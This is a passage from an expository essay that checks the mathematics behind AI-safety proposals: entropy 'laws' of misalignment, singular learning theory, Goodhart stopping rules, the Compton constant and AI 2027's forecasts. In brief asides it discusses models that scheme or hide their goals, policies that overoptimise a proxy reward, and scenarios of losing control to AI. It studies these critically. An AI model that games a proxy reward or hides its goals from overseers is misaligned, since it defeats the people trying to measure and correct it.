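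Unsupported mathematics can reassure people as well as alarm them. Fadli's formula implies that a model a thousand times larger would need only about 30% more alignment work. He calls this slow growth "a quantitative basis for hope", but that basis has no better support than the threshold does.

### Measuring drift in real models

In December 2025 Fadli moved from the simulation to real language models, sorting their replies into five categories. The paper reports that less-aligned models gained 0.013 nats of entropy per step over 1,000 simulated interactions. At that rate they would gain 13 nats, but entropy over five categories cannot exceed 1.61 nats. A model starting from zero would pass the reported final average of 0.70 after about 54 steps and reach the maximum after about 124.

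This seems to have happened because Fadli assumed in the methods section that less-aligned models produce entropy at a constant rate, which can't continue for long when S has a maximum. In one of the paper's own case studies, a conversational model's entropy rose from 0.32 to 0.68 over 500 interactions. That is about 0.0007 nats per interaction, an eighteenth of the headline rate.

From the headline rate, Fadli infers that further training supplies the aligned models with 0.012 to 0.013 nats of alignment work per step. One of them, Llama 3 70B, has 70 billion parameters, so with λ = 1.2 the earlier threshold would be about 15. The model receives about a thousandth of that, yet Fadli reports that it is stable. The comparison is rough because the two papers measure time differently, but a thousandfold gap needs an explanation. Fadli presents the measurements as support for the Second Law of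 Intelligence without comparing them with its threshold.

The word "work" is also doubtful here, because Fadli describes continuous effort, whereas a model's training may have ended months before it answers a question. Developers normally don't change a model's parameters while it is answering, so nobody is correcting it at every step. Its behaviour can still change during a long conversation because it reads what came before, and that change is worth measuring.

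In two of the four model families, Fadli had no access to a version without alignment training and compared one finished assistant with another. For Gemini, the "base" model was the previous version, 1.0 Pro. Fadli acknowledges that these comparisons show only relative differences.

The faults could do harm in the proposed uses. Fadli describes an alarm that takes 50 replies to each new prompt and triggers retraining if the entropy has changed by more than 0.001 nats since the previous prompt. Suppose 48 replies to one prompt are good and two are misaligned, while 47 replies to the next are good and three are misaligned. The entropy changes by 0.059 nats, 59 times the limit. The alarm would go off almost constantly, even when the replies improved, because it measures only the size of the change.

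Fadli also suggests that regulators could cap entropy at 0.2 nats, but a model that gave misaligned help every single time would pass.

Much of the method would still be useful without entropy. Most safety tests take a single snapshot, as Fadli says, and asking a model the same questions every week could reveal changes that a snapshot misses. Three people labelled each of the 1,500 training examples and mostly agreed, and the classifier trained on them was right 94% of the time. A developer could use it to plot the share of replies in each category over time. It would wrongly label about 2% of good replies as misaligned help, so the developer would need to correct for these errors when few replies are bad, but a rise in the share of bad replies from 2% to 10% would be easy to see.

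### Other laws of disorder

Fadli is not the only one to have proposed such a law. Liu (2026), in *Intelligence Entropy Principle and the ADE Stability Engineering Framework*, claims that disorder in groups of AI agents grows as

S(t) = S₀e^(αt),

where α is a growth rate. Liu's S is a composite score, so the limits on Shannon entropy don't apply to it. Liu also says that this is an engineering principle and not a physical law, and warns that confusing the two would create false expectations of precise measurement.

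Even so, the formula explains less than Liu claims. He says it "perfectly explains" why groups of agents do well in short tests and then suddenly collapse, but exponential growth has no sudden change. If α is 0.05, disorder doubles about every 14 units of time throughout, and the moment of collapse depends on how much disorder somebody decides to tolerate.

Liu's most useful finding is a good reason to verify that messages between agents arrive, and it does not depend on an entropy law. In about 100,000 trials, messages silently failed to arrive 69% to 98% of the time when nothing checked for them. A fixed procedure for verifying delivery reduced the failures to about zero.

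Other researchers worry about entropy falling in "model collapse", in which models trained on other models' output gradually lose variety. Whether more entropy is good or bad depends on what is varying, so it can't be judged by analogy with heat.

There is little sign so far that any of these laws has influenced other researchers. The only clear citation of Fadli's first paper is in his second, and a more ambitious theory that appeared in June 2026 doesn't cite him.

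### A Second Law of Value

Qian (2026) draws the analogy more carefully. *A Mathematical Theory of Value* treats value as the rate at which an agent turns a resource into progress towards its goal. Its central formula is easiest to understand as a bet.

Suppose that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a bookmaker who thinks it is fair pays two dollars for every dollar on the winning side. A gambler believes that heads comes up 80% of the time. In every round she puts 80% of her money on heads and 20% on tails. Let q be the true probabilities, p her beliefs and r the bookmaker's. Her long-run growth rate is

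G = D(q‖r) − D(q‖p),

where D(q‖p) = Σ q ln(q/p) measures how far the beliefs p are from the truth q. The first term is what a perfectly informed gambler would gain, and the second is what this gambler loses by being wrong:

G = 0.020 − 0.105 = −0.085.

Calculating directly gives the same result. Heads multiplies her money by 1.6 and tails by 0.4, and 0.6 ln 1.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 is also −0.085. She typically loses about 8% of her money per round, although she is right that the coin favours heads. Someone who knew the true odds would typically gain about 2% per round, and someone who accepted the bookmaker's odds would break even.

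This mathematics is substantive, because words alone could not show that her overconfidence loses her more than her knowledge gains. Most of it comes from the engineer John Kelly, who linked betting to information theory in 1956. Qian credits both Kelly and a 2012 paper by Susanne Still and colleagues that connected poor prediction with wasted heat.

Qian calls the formula a Second Law of Value because the loss D(q‖p), like the entropy produced in a physical process, can never be negative. But he says the analogy is limited because value depends on the agent's goal and on the baseline r, whereas thermodynamic entropy doesn't depend on what anyone wants. The law is therefore not a consequence of statistical mechanics. Fadli, by contrast, presented his own analogy as more than a metaphor.

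Qian overstates one of the similarities he keeps, that the loss falls steadily as an agent learns. Learning reduces the loss over time if it goes well, but not at every step. Someone who correctly believes that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and then sees three tails in a row, may reasonably lower the estimate and end up further from the truth.

### Is the loss really misalignment?

Qian also calls the gambler's loss "misalignment". In AI safety, misalignment usually means that a system has the wrong goal. The gambler wants to make money, and her bets serve that goal as well as her beliefs allow. She loses only because she has a mistaken belief about a coin. An AI system that pursued a harmful goal with accurate beliefs would have no loss of this kind.

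Qian himself explains why the two differ. Beliefs can be checked against the world, because the coin really does land heads 60% of the time, but no fact about the world determines what an agent should want. Later in the paper he uses "misalignment" for the distance between a group's goals and the intended ones, which is much closer to the usual meaning. "Model error", which Qian also uses, is a better name for the gambler's case. The formula can show that overconfidence is expensive, but not whether an AI system's goals are acceptable.

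One of Qian's axioms forces value to be a logarithm, though he acknowledges that a different axiom would have led to a straight line. With a logarithm, dividing a fixed budget in the best way produces a sum of terms like k ln k, which is the form of Shannon's entropy. The axiom therefore already implied the entropy, but Qian takes the way it keeps reappearing "unbidden" as a sign that the theory is "real rather than decorative".

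Qian claimed in earlier versions that the growth rates of several agents observing the same world can't add up to more than the world's entropy. An outside reviewer pointed out that two agents who both see a fair coin before betting can each double their money every round. Each agent's growth rate is then ln 2, so the total is twice the coin's entropy. Qian withdrew the claim and explained the error, but he still writes in a later section that the agents obeyed the old limit.

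Qian's experiments support the part of the theory about betting better than the part about goals. He gave ten small language models three kinds of question and calculated how much information each model's answers gave about the correct answers. On new questions, the growth rate of a bettor using the model's answers rose almost one for one with this information. On the questions used to set the bets, the two quantities are equal by definition, as Qian says. The result therefore mainly shows that each model's pattern of mistakes carried over to new questions.

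In the half about goals, the gap between actual and intended goals in a population of agents should settle at ‖Vg‖/γ, where V measures how much the agents' goals differ, g how strongly the environment rewards departing from the intended goal, and γ how strongly overseers pull the agents back. Qian concludes that governments and companies should fix incentives before spending on oversight. But halving g shrinks the gap as much as doubling γ does, so which should come first depends on what each costs, which the formula does not include.

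Qian tried to test this law on a population of agents running Claude Opus 4.8, with the predictions fixed in advance. In all 72 runs, the agents' goals became too similar for the law to apply. So he withdrew it as a description of the language models tested so far, but kept the advice to put incentives before oversight.

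## Geometry and statistical physics in the study of trained networks, 2009 to 2026

Fadli and Qian each modelled a law of AI on the second law of thermodynamics. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe also used ideas from physics, but to solve a problem in statistics. The usual formulas for comparing statistical models assume that every setting of a model's parameters gives a different function, which isn't true of neural networks. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by a and then by b will multiply it by 6 whether a = 2 and b = 3 or a = 1 and b = 6. Statisticians call such models singular. Watanabe's 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* sets out a theory of how they learn, now called singular learning theory.

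A network can usually fit its training data in many ways, and safety researchers took up the theory because they want to know which one it will learn. Evan Hubinger had raised the same question about scheming when he argued for counting parameter settings instead of behaviours.

### Room around a solution

Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and its loss is w². The values of w with a loss below a small ε lie between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2), a width of 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴ instead, the width is 2ε^(1/4). For ε = 0.0001, the two widths are 0.02 and 0.2. The exponent of ε is the learning coefficient, λ, which is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. A lower λ means that more nearby settings fit almost as well.

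With several parameters the width becomes a volume, which shrinks roughly as ε^λ. If the loss rises as the square of the distance in each of d independent directions, λ is d/2. A parameter that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. If the tiny network should multiply by 6, its best settings form the curve ab = 6. The loss rises only in the direction away from the curve, so λ is 1/2 even though there are two parameters.

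In larger networks, the best settings can form surfaces that cross themselves. Watanabe handled these crossings with resolution of singularities, a geometric technique that the nonprofit Resolution is partly named after. The geometry is substantive here because he needed it to prove that the volume follows a simple law at all.

### Free energy

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for each parameter setting and updates it on the data. After n examples, the probability of a setting w is proportional to its prior multiplied by exp(−nL(w)), where L is the average loss per example. Adding this up over the settings near a solution gives a total, Z, and the free energy is F = −ln Z. Watanabe showed that for large n

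F ≈ nL + λ ln n,

where L is now the loss at the solution itself. The first term measures how badly the solution fits the data, and the second how precisely its parameters have to be set. The learner favours the solution with the lowest F.

With one parameter, integrating exp(−nw²) over all w gives √(π/n), whose negative logarithm is ½ ln n minus a constant. Replacing w² with w⁴ makes the integral shrink as n^(−1/4), so the leading term becomes ¼ ln n. For a million examples, ln n is 13.8, so the difference in λ, the coefficient of ln n, comes to about 3.5 nats and makes the w⁴ solution about 32 times as probable. The w² solution could cancel this small advantage with a loss 0.0000035 nats lower per example.

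The name "free energy" reflects a mathematical match with physics. A physical system at temperature T is in a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), and physicists define its free energy as −kT ln Z. If nL replaces E/kT, the formulas are the same. Any result in physics that depends only on this form therefore also holds for Bayesian learning, without a further assumption like the one in Fadli's law that entropy never falls. The match does not involve heat or the second law.

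The formula also predicts sudden changes. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 nats lower than another's, but a λ that is higher by 5. After 1,000 examples, it gains 10 nats from its better fit and loses 35 to its extra complexity, so the learner strongly favours the simpler solution. After 10,000 examples, the gain is 100 nats and the loss 46, so the learner strongly favours the more complex one. The preference switches at about 4,200 examples.

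But developers train networks by gradient descent, not by Bayesian updating. Whether the theory describes the networks they get is a question for experiments.

### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can calculate these volumes directly in billions of dimensions. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate λ by sampling. Their method starts from the trained parameters and takes many small steps. Each step combines a push towards lower loss, some random noise and a pull back towards the start. The estimate is

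λ̂ = (n/ln n) × (average loss along the way − loss at the start).

This gives the right answers in the one-parameter cases. If the probability of w is proportional to exp(−tw²), the average of w² is 1/(2t). If the probability is proportional to exp(−tw⁴), the average of w⁴ is 1/(4t). Multiplying these averages by t, which is n/ln n, gives 1/2 and 1/4.

Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, because the mathematician Miki Aoyagi had worked out the true coefficients for them. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. This was a good test, but a deep linear network can compute only what a single linear layer could. For most other networks the true coefficient is unknown. Mathematicians were still deriving upper limits for three-layer networks in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer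 Neural Networks* (2026).

The team also trained an image classifier with different settings. Larger steps and smaller batches gave lower estimates of λ and better accuracy on new images. Since they couldn't check those estimates against true values, they recommended comparing them only between similar models.

### Stages of training

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the estimates to divide the training of a small language model, with about 3 million parameters, into stages. They set the stage boundaries at plateaus in the λ̂ curve, then examined what the model had learned in each stage.

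| Training steps | What changed in the model |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | It learned which word tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common longer phrases and began to use word positions |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Parts that look back at the previous word formed |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Parts that continue a repeated sequence formed |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

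Together, the parts from the third and fourth stages let the model copy from earlier in a text. If "Ada Lovelace" has already appeared, the model can predict "Lovelace" when "Ada" appears again. Other researchers had found this mechanism without singular learning theory. The stage boundaries are meaningful because they come from a curve that contains no information about words, yet they match changes that people already had reason to care about.

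But the match is looser than the theory might suggest. λ̂ fell in the third stage, whereas it rises in the example above, where the learner moves to a more complex solution as data accumulates. Hoogland and colleagues call a full account of such falls an open problem. They also write that a causal link between the geometry and the model's development has yet to be established, although their title said that the geometry "drives" development. When a journal published the paper in 2025, the title replaced "drives" with "and".

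Later experiments used larger models. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. They stored the parameters less and less precisely until the loss had risen by a fixed amount. Models with a higher λ̂ tolerated less compression, as the theory predicts, because a solution with little room around it needs precise parameters. The relationship was close to linear over much of training. This is useful evidence because compression measures the room around a solution in a different way from λ̂.

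### A test against a known mechanism

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) is the most demanding test so far. Ji, Wang and Sun studied how the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B closes nested brackets, as in ( [ ] ). They switched off parts of the model and traced the effects, without using any geometry, and identified 26 of its 144 components as responsible for this task. Then they measured the geometry around every component at 154 points in training.

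At the end of training, the estimated λ of each component correlated with the damage from removing it, with a rank correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On brackets in ordinary text, the correlation fell to 0.16, so the agreement may not extend far beyond the artificial task.

Ji and colleagues also found that the usual sampling method, under standard settings, moved each parameter by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples did not describe the immediate surroundings of the trained model. When they kept the samples close enough to preserve the predictions, the loss was almost exactly quadratic. In one comparison, including fourth-power terms typically changed the estimate by only 0.03%. The estimate kept growing as they counted weaker and weaker directions, so they found no single value to report as λ.

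In this model, ordinary curvature, which statisticians could measure long before Watanabe, accounted for nearly all of the result. But the wide-ranging sampler detected when the model learned to track the distance to the last open bracket, which the local measurements missed. The standard estimates may be useful even where they measure something other than λ.

### Changing what a model learns

In physics, a susceptibility measures how much a system responds to a small outside influence, for example how strongly a metal becomes magnetised in a weak magnetic field. Physicists can calculate it from the system's random fluctuations without applying the field. Bayesian probabilities have the same form as the probabilities in statistical physics, so the same method predicts how a model would change if one training example counted for more.

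Suppose two parameter settings are equally probable. The first has a loss of 1 on a training example and 2 on a benchmark, and the second has losses of 3 and 4. The average benchmark loss is 3, and the covariance of the two losses is 1. The rule multiplies the extra weight given to the example by this covariance, so an extra weight of 0.1 should lower the average benchmark loss by 0.1 × 1, to 2.9. The direct calculation multiplies the two probabilities by e^(−0.1) and e^(−0.3) and rescales them to 0.55 and 0.45, which also gives 2.90.

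*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) uses susceptibilities to look for structure inside models. It reports 510 interpretable groups of responses in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, about half of which matched features found by a more established method. In *Patterning* (2026), George Wang and Daniel Murfet reversed the calculation to find which changes to the data would produce a desired change in the model. By reweighting the data, they could speed up or delay the formation of the copying mechanism in a small model. Intervening in this way gives stronger evidence than observing that two curves coincide.

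Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores answers so that developers can train another model to produce high-scoring ones, and many reward models favour long, heavily formatted answers. The benchmark RM-Bench has a Hard section, in which the correct answer is shorter or plainer than the wrong one, and an Easy section, in which it is longer or more formatted. The team estimated how each of 74,508 training pairs affected the model's loss on each section, calculated new weights for the pairs, and trained the model again. These are the averages over five runs:

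| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The method raised the Hard score at the expense of the Easy one, as the team intended. A simpler reweighting by length alone did far worse. The new weights also reduced the bias in models of 2 billion and 27 billion parameters without being recalculated, which suggests that the weights reflect something about the data.

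The team used RM-Bench both to calculate the weights and to judge the result, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings, so neither benchmark was a fresh test. Nearly all of the gain came from chat, mathematics and safety questions, with almost none on code. On safety questions that a model should answer, Easy accuracy fell from 96% to 52%. Wang and colleagues made good use of the method by tracing most of that drop to a small class of training pairs.

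The success also supports singular learning theory less than it may appear to. The covariance rule is a general fact about Bayesian averages, and statisticians used a version of it in the 1990s. It would hold even if λ were always d/2. The theory's geometry helps justify the estimates, but the experiment doesn't test that geometry.

### Skalse's criticism

In November 2023 the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise (do well on new data). A network with 500,000 parameters can fit 50,000 images even with random labels, so fitting them doesn't require learning a rule that works on new images. Yet the network usually learns one, as in Belrose and Pope's picture-sorting example.

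Enthusiasts had suggested that networks favour solutions with a low λ, and that these solutions generalise well because they are simple. Skalse objected that a low λ need not mean a simple function. Whether it does depends on how a model maps parameters to functions, and the general theory makes no assumption about that mapping.

A model with one parameter, w, illustrates his point. Its output is 2w − w² times a wildly wiggling curve. At w = 0 the output is a flat line. If that is the right answer, the loss near w = 0 rises in proportion to w², so λ is 1/2. At w = 1 the output is the full curve. If the full curve is the right answer, the loss rises as the fourth power of the distance from w = 1, because 2w − w² peaks there and barely changes nearby. The wiggling curve therefore has a λ of 1/4, lower than the flat line's.

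Skalse's own example was a polynomial machine with 15 parameters, in which the constant term is a single parameter and the coefficient of x⁴ is a product of five. He thought x⁴ had the lowest λ. Murfet, a mathematician and co-author of most of the experiments described above, doubted this in the comments and seems to have been right. Fixing each of the five coefficients adds 1/2 to λ, whether it is fixed at 0 or 1, so all the polynomials Skalse compared have a λ of 5/2. But Murfet accepted that somebody could build a machine of the kind Skalse had in mind.

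Murfet thought the theory came close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, but he agreed that it was far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on real problems. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. He had never objected to treating networks as Bayesian learners, since he thought gradient descent gave similar results in practice. Another commenter thought the difference between gradient descent and Bayesian learning mattered much more than people realised.

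Skalse preferred an explanation like Hubinger's, in which training tends to find simple functions because far more parameter settings produce them. He expected low λ and simplicity to go together in real networks, but said this was an extra assumption. He argued that anyone who makes that assumption no longer needs the theory to explain generalisation.

The two men also discussed how people had presented the theory. Jesse Hoogland, who led the study of training stages, had written a post called "Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick". Murfet called the title clickbait but defended the more careful text below it. He had met people who believed the theory had solved the second question, and he thought Skalse's complaint about the messaging was fair. Liam Carroll, who had written a post called "Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor", answered that hardly anyone had heard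 of the theory when he wrote his post, so it had been reasonable "to err on the side of grabbing attention". Skalse thought most readers would never get far enough into the mathematics to see what it did and didn't prove.

Skalse also objected that the theorems concern unlimited data. Dmitry Vaintrob similarly warns in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that the errors for a large network with limited data could be enormous. If the loss is w⁴ + 0.001w², for example, the second term dominates very close to zero, so λ is 1/2. But with far fewer than a million examples, the learner can't distinguish values of w that close to zero, and it behaves as if λ were 1/4.

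### The case for safety

In his September 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland compared AI to early steam engines, which people built before they had the science to prevent disasters. He hopes that singular learning theory will let developers see what a model has learned and choose data that makes it learn the right things. According to a one-sentence summary on an event page for the talk, which is not in Hoogland's words, the theory "explains why neural networks generalize". Murfet had declined to make that claim two years earlier.

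The work on reward models is a first step towards choosing data in this way. Wang and colleagues argue that developers who can't control a trivial preference for long answers have little reason to expect to control anything more serious. They are right, but success with answer length doesn't show that the method would work on a model that was hiding its goals, and none of these experiments involved such a model.

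λ also cannot yet settle the argument about scheming. It describes the region around a solution that training has already found, but Hubinger's count must include the solutions that training might have found instead. λ is only an exponent, and two solutions with the same exponent can have very different volumes. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the volume itself at a chosen tolerance, which is closer to the quantity required for the count.

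### The geometry of Goodhart's law

Skalse also helped develop a geometric theory of Goodhart's law. The law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023), which Skalse co-authored, explains why this happens to systems trained on an imperfect reward function, which the paper calls a proxy.

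Some researchers describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a shape with flat sides. A reward function is a direction in this space, and training moves the policy's point as far as possible in that direction.

Suppose a robot takes four minutes to collect a piece of litter and three to water a plant. Its owner values each piece collected and each plant watered equally, but the proxy used in training counts only litter. At first the robot collects 4 pieces and waters 12 plants an hour, which takes 52 minutes and is worth 16 to the owner. Training uses up the idle time, and the robot reaches 6 pieces and 12 plants, worth 18. With no idle time left, it can collect three more pieces only by leaving four plants dry, so every further increase in the proxy is a loss for the owner.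 It ends with 15 pieces and no plants, worth 15.

The same picture gives a rule for when to stop training. If developers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, they should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ (for a proxy of length 1). Here the proxy points along the litter axis and the owner's true reward points halfway between the two axes, so the angle is 45° and the threshold is sin 45°, or about 0.71. Before the wall, the gain is 1. Along the wall, the robot moves a distance of 5 to gain 3 pieces, a rate of 0.6, so developers should stop training at the wall, where the owner is best off.

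This mathematics is substantive, because people knew Goodhart's law long before but had no such rule. Karwowski and colleagues proved that the rule works under their assumptions and tested it in small artificial worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. With it, this never happened. The 19.3% is not an estimate for real AI systems, because the researchers drew the reward functions at random, much as the power-seeking theorems shuffle them. (Anyone who wants to use the rule should follow the paper's corollary, since the inequality in its pseudocode is the wrong way round.)

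Stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world, because the rule guards against every true reward within the angle θ, including many that would have kept rising. If the robot's owner had cared only about litter, stopping at the wall would have meant missing 9 of the 15 pieces.

Language models show the same rise and fall. In 2023 Leo Gao and colleagues trained language models against an imperfect reward model and found that quality first improved and then declined, though the decline was smaller with larger reward models. This experiment didn't test the stopping rule, which would be hard to apply to a language model. A state would be all the text so far, so developers could only estimate the frequencies from samples. They would also need to know θ, perhaps by asking experts to judge some of the results. If they set it too low,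 the guarantee no longer holds. With a θ of 30°, sin θ is 0.5, and the robot would carry on past the wall until it had stopped watering the plants.

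## Physics-style numbers in forecasts and policy, from the atomic bomb to 2026

A developer using the stopping rule for Goodhart's law needs a value for θ, and nobody can reliably estimate one for a language model. In May 2025 the MIT physicist Max Tegmark asked AI companies to estimate a much harder number, the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligent system. He called it the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the American atomic bomb project.

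### The Compton constant

Before the first atomic test in July 1945, some physicists worried that the heat might start nuclear fusion in the air and burn up the atmosphere. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* reports that Compton told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he had approved the test after calculating the odds of this at "slightly less" than one in three million. Tegmark wants AI companies to do the same kind of calculation. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* quotes him as saying, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'." His own estimate of the danger from highly advanced AI was 90%.

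The Guardian's figure for the bomb seems to be a slip. Buck's article gives three in one million, which is nine times as high, as the limit above which Compton would have stopped the project. The calculated chance was supposedly slightly below that. John Clark (2001) also remembered "3 parts in a million" in a mailing-list message, *Re: Igniting the atmosphere ref*, but not where he had heard it. In his memoir, published three years before Buck's article, Compton described a stricter condition. He and Robert Oppenheimer had agreed in 1942 that nobody should make the bombs without a firm conclusion that they could not ignite the air or the sea.

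The physicist Emil Konopinski did the main calculation for Edward Teller during the war. The two men and Cloyd Marvin wrote it up in a 1946 report, a year after the test. They imagined a region of air hot enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. Fusion adds energy to the region, while fast-moving electrons radiate energy away. The reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses, so they calculated the ratio of losses to gains and called it the safety factor.

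Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed a rate that they considered extravagantly high. Even then, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6. It got that low only at around 100 billion degrees, and reaching that temperature would have taken a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres. They also left out the energy that electrons lose by colliding with light, a process called Compton scattering.

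The 1.6 is a ratio of two rates, not a probability. Converting it to a probability would require an estimate of how likely the physicists were to have got the rates wrong by enough to cancel the margin. The report contains no such estimate, and three in a million cannot be derived from it. Hans Bethe, who checked the work, said in 1991 that Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible", as quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Enrico Fermi was joking when he took bets on the end of the world at the test site, and physicists already knew that it could not happen.

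Bomb physicists did make large mistakes. Clark recalls that they expected the 1954 Bravo test to yield about 5 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the bomb as inert. An error of that size would wipe out a margin of 1.6, though not the much wider margin at temperatures a real bomb could reach. Such errors also make any calculated risk of three in a million hard to believe. If only one careful calculation in a thousand contained a fatal mistake, the chance of such a mistake would be more than 300 times larger than the calculated risk. Konopinski and his co-authors acknowledged that their argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support, and recommended more work.

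Researchers don't even agree on which gains and losses to count when estimating the risk of losing control over AI. The paper behind Tegmark's call, which he wrote with three MIT students, models how well weaker AI systems could oversee stronger ones. Other researchers would start elsewhere, and that choice can affect the estimate more than the data do. Suppose a company identifies five independent ways its safeguards might fail, each with a probability of 50%. If people lose control only when all five failures happen, the probability is about 3%. If any one failure is enough, it is about 97%. Known physics determined how to combine the rates at Los Alamos, but the company has no comparable theory for choosing between 3% and 97%.

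Tegmark also hopes that a standard calculation by several companies would create political pressure for safety rules. It might, but the companies could agree on a wrong number if they shared a mistaken assumption. A better reason for the request is that a company that had to publish a calculation would have to state its assumptions, which outsiders could then challenge, as physicists could challenge the assumed fusion rate. The word "constant" is unhelpful, though, because this probability, unlike the speed of light, would differ between AI systems and change whenever a company improved its safeguards.

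### The growth curve in AI 2027

In April 2025, a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and people may lose control of them soon afterwards. The group chose 2027 as a plausible year. None of the authors thought it was the median date, with the event equally likely to come before or after it.

A timelines model accompanied the story. It forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning a system that could do the programming work of an AI company's best engineers faster and more cheaply. One version of the model started from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures how long people take to complete a range of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. It calls this length the AI's time horizon, and reported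 in March 2025 that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months.

The forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, had to decide how the trend would continue. They gave a probability of 40 to 45% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the second takes 5.4 and the third 4.86. The total for infinitely many doublings is

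6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60 months.

So the time horizon becomes infinite after exactly five years, just as von Foerster's population formula put infinity in November 2026. This is how the two curves compare for an AI that starts with a horizon of 15 minutes:

| Doublings | Length of task | Time needed if every doubling takes 6 months | Time needed if each takes 10% less than the last |
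|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 256 hours | 5 years | 3.3 years |
| 20 | 131 working years | 10 years | 4.4 years |
| 40 | 137 million working years | 20 years | 4.9 years |

If each doubling takes less time than the last, the starting point has little effect on the forecast date. Suppose the AI starts with a horizon about a billion times shorter, less than a millionth of a second. It then needs 40 doublings instead of 10 to reach tasks of 256 hours. The extra doublings delay it by 15 years on the ordinary exponential curve, but by only 20 months on the curve with shrinking doubling times. The date in the second forecast therefore comes mainly from the assumed curve, with little influence from what AI can do today.

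In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long examination of the model, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. He argued that the case for shrinking doubling times was conceptually flawed, that the supposedly exponential alternative was not exponential, that the graphs were made up, and that the model left out important variables. The code was only about 300 lines long, but he did not count that against the model.

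The forecasters had a reason for their curve. People can keep working on a project for years, so an AI that could match them at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by METR's measure, without anything being physically infinite. This is a reason to expect the curve to steepen at some point, but it doesn't show that the steepening had begun by 2025, or that each doubling would take 10% less time rather than 3%.

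Lifland helped check the critique before publication and had already released a revised model on 8 June. titotal considered it an improvement but wrote that most of his objections still stood. Lifland accepted that the model had flaws but defended it as the "least bad" one available. He also argued that publishing it let others see and criticise the reasoning behind the dates.

titotal's main worry was about "people taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them". The reply *The practical value of flawed models* defends using such models because people have to plan for the future somehow. Its author tried the code, found the shrinking doubling times suspicious, and set their probability to about zero. This is a sensible way to use a flawed model, but it depends on knowing which assumption to distrust, and a reader who saw only the story and its date wouldn't have known.

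*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* also found titotal too demanding about how closely a model should match the past. A poor match is a good reason to doubt a curve. But many curves that agree about the past disagree about the next five years, so a good match is only a weak reason to trust one. Another forecaster, who had commented on a draft of the critique, used METR's data to get a median of 2030 and put less than 10% on 2027.

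In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model. The new model's date for full automation of coding was several years later than the April version's, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before then.

Progress has accelerated. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its AI capabilities index rose almost twice as fast in the latest two years of data as in the previous two, and that METR's time horizons began growing about 40% faster in October 2024. This counts against a single steady exponential. But a single 40% speedup shortens the doubling time from seven months to five, and a trend that keeps doubling every five months never reaches infinity. The evidence would support the forecasters' curve only if the doubling time kept shrinking.

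The forecast relied on careful measurements of time horizons, but the 10% was a judgement. Running the simulation thousands of times does not test that judgement, since every run assumes it. If superhuman coders arrive on the predicted date, that won't confirm the 10% either, because fast but ordinary exponential growth could produce the same date.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using perplexity, a number companies can measure, to compare AI models and to inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It applies to a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word).

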